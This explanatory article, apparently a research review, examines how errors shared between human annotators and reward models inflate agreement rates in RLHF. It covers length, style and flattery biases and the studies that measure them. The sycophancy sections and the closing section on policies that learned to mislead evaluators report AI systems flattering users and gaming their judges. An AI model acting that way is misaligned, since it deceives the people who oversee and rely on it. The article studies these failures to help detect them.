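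Language models write some preference labels, and the model that writes them may be closely related to the reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated human annotators with several language models and found that agreement between the simulated annotators depended mostly on the underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models used as judges tend to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Perplexity's Decider, whose developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data. One of the three judges was a closely related model. The judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against 47.9% expected. They overlapped more with Jev, whose training data is undisclosed, so the comparison doesn't show that AI-written labels caused the overlap.

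Hard cases can make two raters' errors correlate even if neither rater has learned anything from the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. Shared difficulty of this kind may do little harm. In the earlier example, where both raters are always right on 45.2% of pairs and guess on the rest, their errors correlate at 0.31. But each rater shares only half of the other's errors, so their agreement rate still equals their accuracy. Shared difficulty becomes a problem when something makes both raters favour the same wrong answer.

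### How strongly human and model errors correlate

Two studies from 2026 measured this directly, though with general-purpose AI models rather than reward models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors, and 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

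In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Human and model errors were largely uncorrelated, but the four models' errors correlated strongly with each other.

If annotators are right 80% of the time and a model is right 70% of the time, they would agree 62% of the time if their errors were independent. The correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found would raise that to 77%. A reward model's correlation with its annotators may well be higher, since it learned from their labels, while the models in that study had not learned from the participants' answers.

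People and models can also struggle with different kinds of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that, across 19 kinds of question, AI models tended to do better where people did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This correlation is based on average accuracy for each kind of question, so people and models could still have missed many of the same individual questions. The human mistakes were also mostly slips rather than signs of a misleading question. A reviewer blamed the person for 244 of the 248 wrong answers.

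Shi and colleagues also tested what happens when people see a model's suggestions, as annotators using an AI tool might. Some participants saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, before choosing. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini split questions into parts and pre-filled many of the answers, human accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

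The Sonnet figures imply that the error correlation across all questions rose from about 0.39 to 0.62. The share of questions on which people and Sonnet were both right or both wrong rose from 72% to 82%. On two-way choices, that share is the agreement rate. An AI tool could therefore add ten percentage points to an agreement rate without making the annotators or the model more accurate. Participants weren't randomly assigned to conditions, so some of the change may come from differences between the groups.

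### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older one that makes mistakes. They measure a test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it flags, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people it clears. The usual reference test for typhoid is blood culture, which almost never flags an uninfected person but misses about half of infections.

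Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, constructed an example with a new test whose true sensitivity is 80%. Imagine 200 infected patients. The new test flags 160 of them, and blood culture flags 100. If the two tests err independently among infected patients, the new test flags 80 of the 100 that blood culture found, so its apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. If their results correlate at 0.4 among infected patients, the share that both tests flag is:

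0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.48

That is 96 of the 100 patients with positive cultures, so the apparent sensitivity is 96%. The new test is no better than before, because it still flags 160 patients in total. It now finds only 64 of the 100 infections that blood culture missed, but this would not show up in a study that uses blood culture as the reference.

Many of the methods that correct for a faulty reference need its errors to be independent of the new test's. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulated two correction methods that use the reference's known sensitivity and specificity to correct the new test's. When errors were independent, the method of Staquet and colleagues recovered the true values, but Brenner's did not. Both methods failed when errors were clearly correlated.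 On real data from 261 patients with HIV, the measured sensitivity of a test for precancerous cells was 65%. Staquet's method corrected it to 89% and Brenner's to 50%. The 89% is the better estimate if the test and the reference biopsy err independently, but the correction can't establish that they do.

Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, also correct for unreliable readers of the test results, using kappa to estimate the readers' accuracy. They state that the results must be independent given the patient's true condition. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) notes that this differs from errors being independent overall, since one test may fail mostly on sick patients and another mostly on healthy ones. The difference matters less for preference pairs in random order, where "the first response is better" and "the second response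 is better" should be equally hard to judge.

Agreement data cannot reveal the correlation, because different combinations of accuracy and correlation produce identical agreement rates:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators' accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 87.5% | 70% |
| Error correlation between annotators | 0 | 0.44 |
| Error correlation between model and annotators | 0 | 0.49 |
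| Annotators' agreement with each other | 82% | 82% |
| Reward model's agreement with annotators | 80% | 80% |

The developer sees only the last two rows. Testing more pairs would make the 82% and 80% figures more precise, but would not show which column is true.

Adding raters doesn't solve this, because the number of unknowns grows faster than the number of independent measurements. With three raters making two-way choices, the agreement data show only how often each rater is the odd one out, which gives three independent numbers. There are seven unknowns: three error rates, three overlaps between two raters, and one overlap among all three. Wu and colleagues had 13 classifiers and would have had 8,191 unknown error rates, so they made the problem solvable by assuming that the classifiers' errors were independent.

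Statistical checks do not reliably detect a false assumption of independence. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four diagnostic tests. The first two tests had correlated results among sick patients. The researchers fitted a model that assumed independence and ran the standard checks, which flagged the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model typically overestimated the correlated tests' sensitivity by about 9 percentage points.

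Researchers therefore bring in knowledge from outside the data. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for correlation even when its presence is uncertain, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. They say correlation commonly arises when tests work by the same mechanism or when severe cases are easier for every test to detect. Because two tests measure the same biological process, *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, does not treat them as independent. By that reasoning, researchers should not assume that a reward model is independent of the people whose labels trained it.

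*Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on testing for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, discusses a more direct remedy, which is to establish the truth for some of the cases (a partial gold standard). A developer can do the same with preference pairs, and the most informative pairs to check may be those on which the model and annotator agreed. In the first example, both were wrong on 19% of the agreed pairs when the model was the 70% one, and on 4% when it was the 85% one. Checking 100 randomly chosen agreed pairs would therefore find about 19 errors for the 70% model and 4 for the 85% model. Checking only the disagreements would show whether the model is better or worse than its annotators, but would miss all the errors they share.

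### How many independent raters a panel is worth

A larger panel of annotators reduces random error. If n raters make independent errors, the variance of their average error rate is 1/n of one rater's. If their errors have an average correlation of r, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The panel is therefore worth this many independent raters:

Effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, five raters count as 2.8 independent raters, ten as 3.6 and a hundred as 4.8. No panel can count as more than 1/r, which is 5.

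The best-measured examples are panels of AI judges rather than human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each, on 1,133 preference pairs. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In comparisons between AI systems on samples of 100 pairs from one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once did so in 52%.

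More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Some of that overlap could come from wrong reference labels, since every judge that gets such a pair right appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three judges with fully independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that label noise made little difference, but they tested this with the ten weaker judges, whose real errors would far outnumber the apparent errors caused by wrong labels.

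Combining different kinds of judges raised the effective number more than adding similar ones. The errors of these leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number measures how much independent information a panel provides and does not predict how often its majority will be right.

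In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even more overlap in errors among nine models from seven families. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average error correlation was 0.39, making the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached a majority accuracy of about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

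People seem to make more varied errors than language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models forecasting events, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At those values, ten people would count as 2.7 to 5.3 independent people. Kohli's effective numbers are also higher for human annotators, at 4.0 to 5.8, than for the AI judges. But these human figures may be too high, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 annotators as the right one, so any mistake that most people make counts as correct.

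A larger panel cannot remove a mistake that most of its members make. Suppose that 15% of test pairs contain a trap, such as a confident wrong answer, and each annotator falls for it 80% of the time. On all other pairs, each annotator errs independently 10% of the time. A reward model that has learned the same mistake gets all of the trap pairs wrong and all other pairs right, so its true accuracy is 85%. Its agreement rate is 88.5% with a single annotator and 98.4% with the majority of five. A perfect reward model's agreement rate would be 79.5% with one annotator and 85.1% with the majority of five, so going from one annotator to five widens the flawed model's lead from 9 points to 13.

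## Testing for a shared preference for length and style

A preference for long, neatly formatted answers is the easiest to test for among the preferences that annotators and reward models may share, because a program can count words, headings and bold phrases without judging the content. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models' scores rose with length and that policies trained on those scores gave longer answers.

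A developer can test for a shared preference in four ways. The quickest takes minutes and uses pairs that already have labels, while the most laborious requires new text and new human judgments.

### Scoring a rule that always picks the longer response

The easiest test is to measure how often a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with human labels. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested such a rule alongside 13 reward models. Their human labels were 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They also built pairs with automatically checked labels by sampling 32 answers to a prompt from one model, checking each against a known solution or a program's test cases, and pairing right answers with wrong ones.

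| | Agreement with votes | Picks the correct answer (mean of five sets) | Picks the correct program (MBPP-Plus) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 74% |
| Longer-response rule | 59.8% | 46% | 31% |

Athene-RM-70B agreed with the voters more often than any other reward model, at 16.6 points above guessing. The length rule was 9.8 points above guessing and agreed with them more often than five of the 13 reward models did. One of those five was OffsetBias, which was designed to resist biases such as length. A developer who had only the votes would have ranked OffsetBias just below the length rule, although OffsetBias was 18 points better at finding correct answers.

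The most striking result is in coding, where the correct program was the longer one only 31% of the time. A rule that always picked the shorter program would have scored about 69%, assuming few ties in length, and only OffsetBias clearly beat that. Yet when Chatbot Arena's visitors asked coding questions, the longer answer won 61.4% of their votes. The two sets contain different questions, so this doesn't prove the voters wrong, but it is a good reason to check their choices by running some of the code.

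The baseline shows how much agreement is possible without reading the responses, but not whether a particular reward model gets its agreement that way. A model that scores below the rule can still be useful. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest agreement of all, 56.6%. But when Frick and colleagues used its choices to rank the 20 chat models that wrote the answers, the ranking correlated at 0.95 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.34 for the length rule's ranking.

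### Splitting the pairs by which response won

The second test uses the same labels. The developer separates the pairs in which annotators chose the longer response from those in which they chose the shorter one, and calculates the agreement rate for each group. Frick and colleagues published the figures for votes that the shorter response won. The last column below is an estimate from the other two, assuming that the shorter response won about 42% of the votes:

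| | All votes | Shorter response won | Longer response won (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 74% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% | 80% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 57% |
| Longer-response rule | 59.8% | 6.1% | 99% |

(The rule should score zero when the shorter response won. The 6.1% probably means that the two counts measured length differently.)

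Starling beats Nemotron when all votes are counted, but does worse than chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. Nemotron is the only one of these models that does better than chance on those pairs.

Some gap is normal even for a reward model with no length bias. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 66% of pairs and each voter is right 80% of the time. The longer response then wins about 60% of the votes. A perfect reward model would agree with 89% of the votes for longer responses but only 67% of the votes for shorter ones, because a larger share of the votes for shorter responses are mistakes. With these voters, a model with Athene's overall agreement and no length bias would show a gap of about 12 points. Athene's gap of roughly 18 points is therefore not alarming, but Starling's gap of 41 points is far too large for voter error alone to explain.

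Noise matters less when someone has checked the labels, as in RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits the RewardBench pairs by whether the better response is longer or shorter. The reward model FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. A much larger model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 96.7% and 95.7%. FsfairX's overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. It would be about 92% if the longer response were better in 80% of pairs, and about 81% if it were better in 20%. The larger model would score about 96% in both cases.

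If the labels haven't been checked, the split still counts errors shared by the annotators and the reward model as successes. It can identify reward models that favor longer responses more than annotators do, but it can't show whether the annotators favor them too much.

### Adding length and formatting to a regression

Long answers also tend to have more headings and lists, so a split by length partly measures formatting too. A regression can estimate several effects at once. It extends the Bradley-Terry model:

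P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g·d))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chat models that wrote the answers, d is the difference in length on a fixed scale, and g is the effect of length on the vote. Headings, lists and bold text each get a similar term. If the two models are equally strong but A's answers are always one unit longer, a g of 0.4 gives A 60% of the votes. A ranking without the length term would place A above B, while one with it would place them level.

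LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, to Chatbot Arena. The group wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. According to Arena, as the site is now called, length had the largest effect and formatting was secondary. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

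To test a reward model, the developer can fit the equation to the human votes and then, on the same pairs, to the reward model's choices. Suppose g is 0.4 for the votes and 1.1 for the reward model. Between equally strong chat models, people would then pick the longer answer 60% of the time and the reward model would pick it 75% of the time, so the reward model's preference for length would be stronger than people's. If g were 0.4 for both, the reward model would match the human preference, but the regression couldn't show whether that preference was good.

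Some evidence suggests that AI judges exaggerate the human preference for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a regression to an AI judge's choices and used it to predict which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of chat models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's human voters could also reward length, so the most likely explanation is that the judge had rewarded it more than they did.

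The regression's main weakness is that answer lengths were not randomly assigned. If stronger answers to hard questions need more words, g will include some of the effect of their quality. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to an answer's emotional tone, acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

### Rewriting a response so that one feature changes

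An experiment avoids this problem by changing the feature directly. The developer asks a language model to make a response longer, for example, without changing anything else. The reward model then scores both versions. However, the language model usually changes something else as well.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a feature that shouldn't matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start the other way. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review that started with a vowel and had typos scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

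The researchers correct for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turned the rewritten review back into one that started with a vowel, and this second version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole dataset, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single rewrite became more misleading as the typos increased. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice is also fairly cheap, at about $60.

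The correction is valid if the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under test. Typos fit both conditions well, but length may not. A rewriter told to lengthen an answer may add facts or mistakes, while one told to shorten it may drop caveats, and these changes don't cancel out.

Reber and colleagues found that length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short responses had suggested. They concluded that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how researchers measured it. But the average effect on the score isn't enough to tell whether people share a reward model's preference, because the model can be nearly neutral about length while people dislike padding.

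### Separating shared tastes from amplified ones

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with people on pairs of responses that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The researchers used double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments per pair. Paid annotators judged the first four features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise in language processing.

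The study tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three general AI models acting as judges. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time, but the results differed greatly between features.

The reward models and people each preferred the version with more list structure 89.5% of the time, and they disagreed on only about 13% to 15% of these pairs. A rule that always picked the more structured version would have matched people on 89.5% of pairs, slightly more often than the reward models did. Agreement would be high if lists really do make these answers better and the models learned something useful, but it would also be high if people just like the look of lists and the models learned to make the same mistake.

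The reward models chose jargon and length more often than people did. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, against 20.9% for people, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Choosing jargon at random 47.5% of the time would have led to disagreement on 48.5% of the pairs, so the reward models predicted people's choices here no better than chance. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% for people. An agreement rate can expose biases like these only on pairs that isolate the feature.

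The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, so comparing averages would not have revealed a problem. But they often chose it on different questions, with a conflict rate of 40.6%. The general AI models preferred the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The conflict rates for length and flattery are less reliable than they look. The researchers measured how well annotators agreed with the majority, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people choosing between two responses at random would average 75%, or about 71% if they could also choose "tie". The annotators scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, so the majority verdict on a single pair was mostly noise, and even a perfect reward model would have conflicted with many of these verdicts. The overall preference for shorter versions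 is more reliable, because people chose the longer version in only about 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. Agreement was much higher on vagueness, at 85.7%, but in that test the annotators knew what the study was about.

The training data suggests how a reward model can learn a preference that people don't have. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary answers, so annotators could have been choosing the expertise. But a reward model is trained only on which response they chose, so it could learn to favor the jargon itself. When people compared versions of an answer rewritten to separate jargon from expertise, they chose the one with more jargon only about a fifth of the time.

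The researchers then trained the reward models further, on new pairs in which the losing response had one of the five features. The average difference between the models' and people's preference for a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

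### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now train against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training had worked for five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words instead of 171. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

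None of the five did. An older model performed at chance with the normal answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrection came from the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer also reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

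Even a correction of the right size can have side effects. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words and one point for a confident tone. A careful, correct answer of 300 words scores 3, and a confident, wrong answer of 100 words scores 2. If the developer removes the points for length, the careful answer scores 0 and the confident one scores 1. A confident tone still earns one point, but that point now determines which answer scores higher.

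In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in real training. They trained a small language model with a leading reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in a response, and repeated each run with four random seeds. The penalty shortened responses, as intended. But the language model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

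They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test pairs can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. The developer calibrates the correction on those pairs, but training then pushes the policy towards responses that the set may not cover. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another. They recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two policies, through best-of-n or training, and checking how confidence, flattery and correctness change along with length.

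### When longer answers are better

A preference for length is often reasonable, although the discussion so far assumes it is a mistake. An answer that covers the exceptions, shows its working or gives an example needs more words, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. If annotators choose such answers because they are more useful, removing the effect of length also removes some of what the developer wanted the reward model to learn.

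Shinoda and colleagues measured this side effect. Subtracting a small penalty per character from FsfairX's scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% when the better response was shorter, but lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better response was longer. The gain outweighed the loss. For GRM, a smaller reward model that already had almost no length bias, the same penalty gained 1.7 points when the better response was shorter and lost 1.8 when it was longer. A stronger correction can reverse the bias. On RM-Bench, a test set that includes conflict pairs, one method left FsfairX's overall accuracy at 71% but cut it from 88% to 60% on the pairs in which the better response also looked better.

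More votes can't settle whether a preference for length is justified. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator has a personal bias towards some feature. Suppose a longer response beats a shorter one by 0.8 on the model's scale, which gives it 69% of the votes. It could be better by 0.8 and the annotators unbiased, or it could be better by 0.2 and the annotators share a bias of 0.6 towards length. Both explanations predict the same votes. Enough votes will reveal that one annotator's bias is 0.5 stronger than another's, but not how strong either bias is.

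Adjudicated labels can, because they come from outside the votes. Suppose a developer takes 200 pairs in which one response is much longer, and better-placed judges settle which response is actually better. The results might look like this:

| Adjudicated verdict | Pairs | Annotators picked the longer | Reward model picked the longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer response is better | 120 | 108 | 114 |
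| Shorter response is better | 80 | 32 | 44 |

The longer response is better in 60% of the pairs, so a reward model that ignored length would lose useful information. But the annotators picked the longer response 70% of the time. They were wrong on 10% of the pairs in which the longer response was better and on 40% of those in which the shorter one was, so they favored longer responses more than quality justified. The reward model picked the longer response 79% of the time, which means it amplified this bias.

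The same table shows how far to correct the reward model's preference for length. The reward model is right on 150 of the 200 pairs. If a mild length penalty fixes 20 of its errors in favour of long responses and creates 8 new errors in favour of short ones, it will be right on 162. If a harsher penalty fixes 36 and creates 34, it will be right on only 152. Making the reward model choose long and short responses equally often would be an overcorrection, because the longer response is the right choice in 60% of these pairs.

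The verdicts have to be free of the bias under test. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and the ratings favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short. Using expert judges is therefore not enough. Mechanical checks, such as subtracting the train times or running the code, are unaffected by style, but they measure only correctness. For explanations and advice, the developer can have a rewriter put both responses into the same plain format, then ask the judges to list what each response gets right, gets wrong and leaves out. The developer should also decide how much an extra example or a neat list is worth to the reader before looking at the results, because that decision is part of the standard.

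## Finding faults that annotators cannot see

A program can count words and headings, but someone has to check whether a statistic is invented or a quotation is missing from its source. An annotator with a few minutes, no tools and no training in the subject usually doesn't check, and instead judges by signs that often accompany good answers, such as fluent prose, a confident tone and agreement with the user. A reward model trained on those choices learns to reward the same signs, so it makes the same errors as the annotators.

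Suppose that one response in a pair has a serious fault. Annotators notice the fault with probability d and then pick the other response. If they miss it, they go by appearance and pick the faulty response with probability s. So:

P(annotator picks the faulty response) = (1 − d) × s

Suppose annotators choose between a sound response and a faulty one. They notice the fault with probability d and then always pick the sound response. When they miss it, they pick the faulty response with probability s = 0.7. If they notice the fault half the time, they pick the faulty response on 35% of such pairs, and a reward model that fits their choices will favour the sound one. If they notice it a fifth of the time, they pick the faulty response on 56% of pairs, and the reward model will favour that one. The switch happens at d = 1 − 0.5/s, or about 29%, so annotators can catch more than a quarter of the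 faults and still teach the reward model to prefer faulty responses.

### How a confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how tone affects the share of errors that people catch. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and hidden instructions made some of the responses cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error:

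| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Share caught, if every crowdworker flag was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

As the responses became more assertive, the crowdworkers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The 300 checked responses covered five kinds of instruction, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 responses or fewer. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could therefore be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The researchers may have been stricter because they knew what they were testing.

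Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay gave them little time to do it. They earned 60 pence per pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check both responses for seven kinds of error.

Errors that people miss can't lower their ratings, and even the errors they notice may lower them only slightly. In an earlier round with 900 responses, one group marked errors and another rated overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Some of this correlation may be justified, because a model can reasonably sound sure when its answer is likely to be right. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes which.

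### Flattery in preference labels

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and a regression to predict the human choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

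They then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction was a somewhat weak alternative, because it gave the user no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the persuasive false answer 45% of the time.

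Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each flattering answer with a correction that included an explanation. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They didn't necessarily hold the mistaken beliefs, so not knowing the facts explains their errors better than enjoying flattery does. The flattering answers were also unusually persuasive, because a related reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows that annotators and reward models can prefer such answers to corrections, but it doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary data.

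Later studies have supported parts of these 2023 results and narrowed others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested public reward models on prompts in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, comparing 64 responses that agreed with the user against 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

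Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, doubt that annotators generally prefer agreement. They had an AI model grade how far each response endorsed what the user claimed, in three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's crowdworker data, Chatbot Arena's votes, and Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. The grader matched experts' settled judgments on 92.9% of 99 test items. The fourth row below is calculated from the first and third:

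| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Agreement rate of a rule that picks the more agreeable response, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Lead for agreeable responses when the user's factual claim was valid | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
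| Lead when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

People chose the more agreeable response only somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, and often when the user was right. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters wrote the questions themselves and strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the prompt's mistaken claim. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

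A reward model can learn to favor flattery even if annotators make no mistakes. Suppose the user is right in 80% of the training pairs that contain a claim, and annotators always pick the correct response. They then pick the response that agrees with the user 80% of the time. A reward model that only rewards agreement with the user will match the annotators on 80% of these pairs, yet it is wrong whenever the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, and a developer can split the reward model's rate of agreement with annotators in the same way.

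### Training a policy against judges who cannot check

Faults that annotators miss matter more once a policy trains on the reward, because the policy may learn to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to write programs and to answer two-choice questions about long passages, giving an argument for the chosen answer.

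Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer about a passage was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes each and the option to run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. Each question-answering policy was trained on one of two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

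Training barely improved correctness in any of the three experiments, but evaluators approved of more answers and accepted more of the wrong ones:

| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
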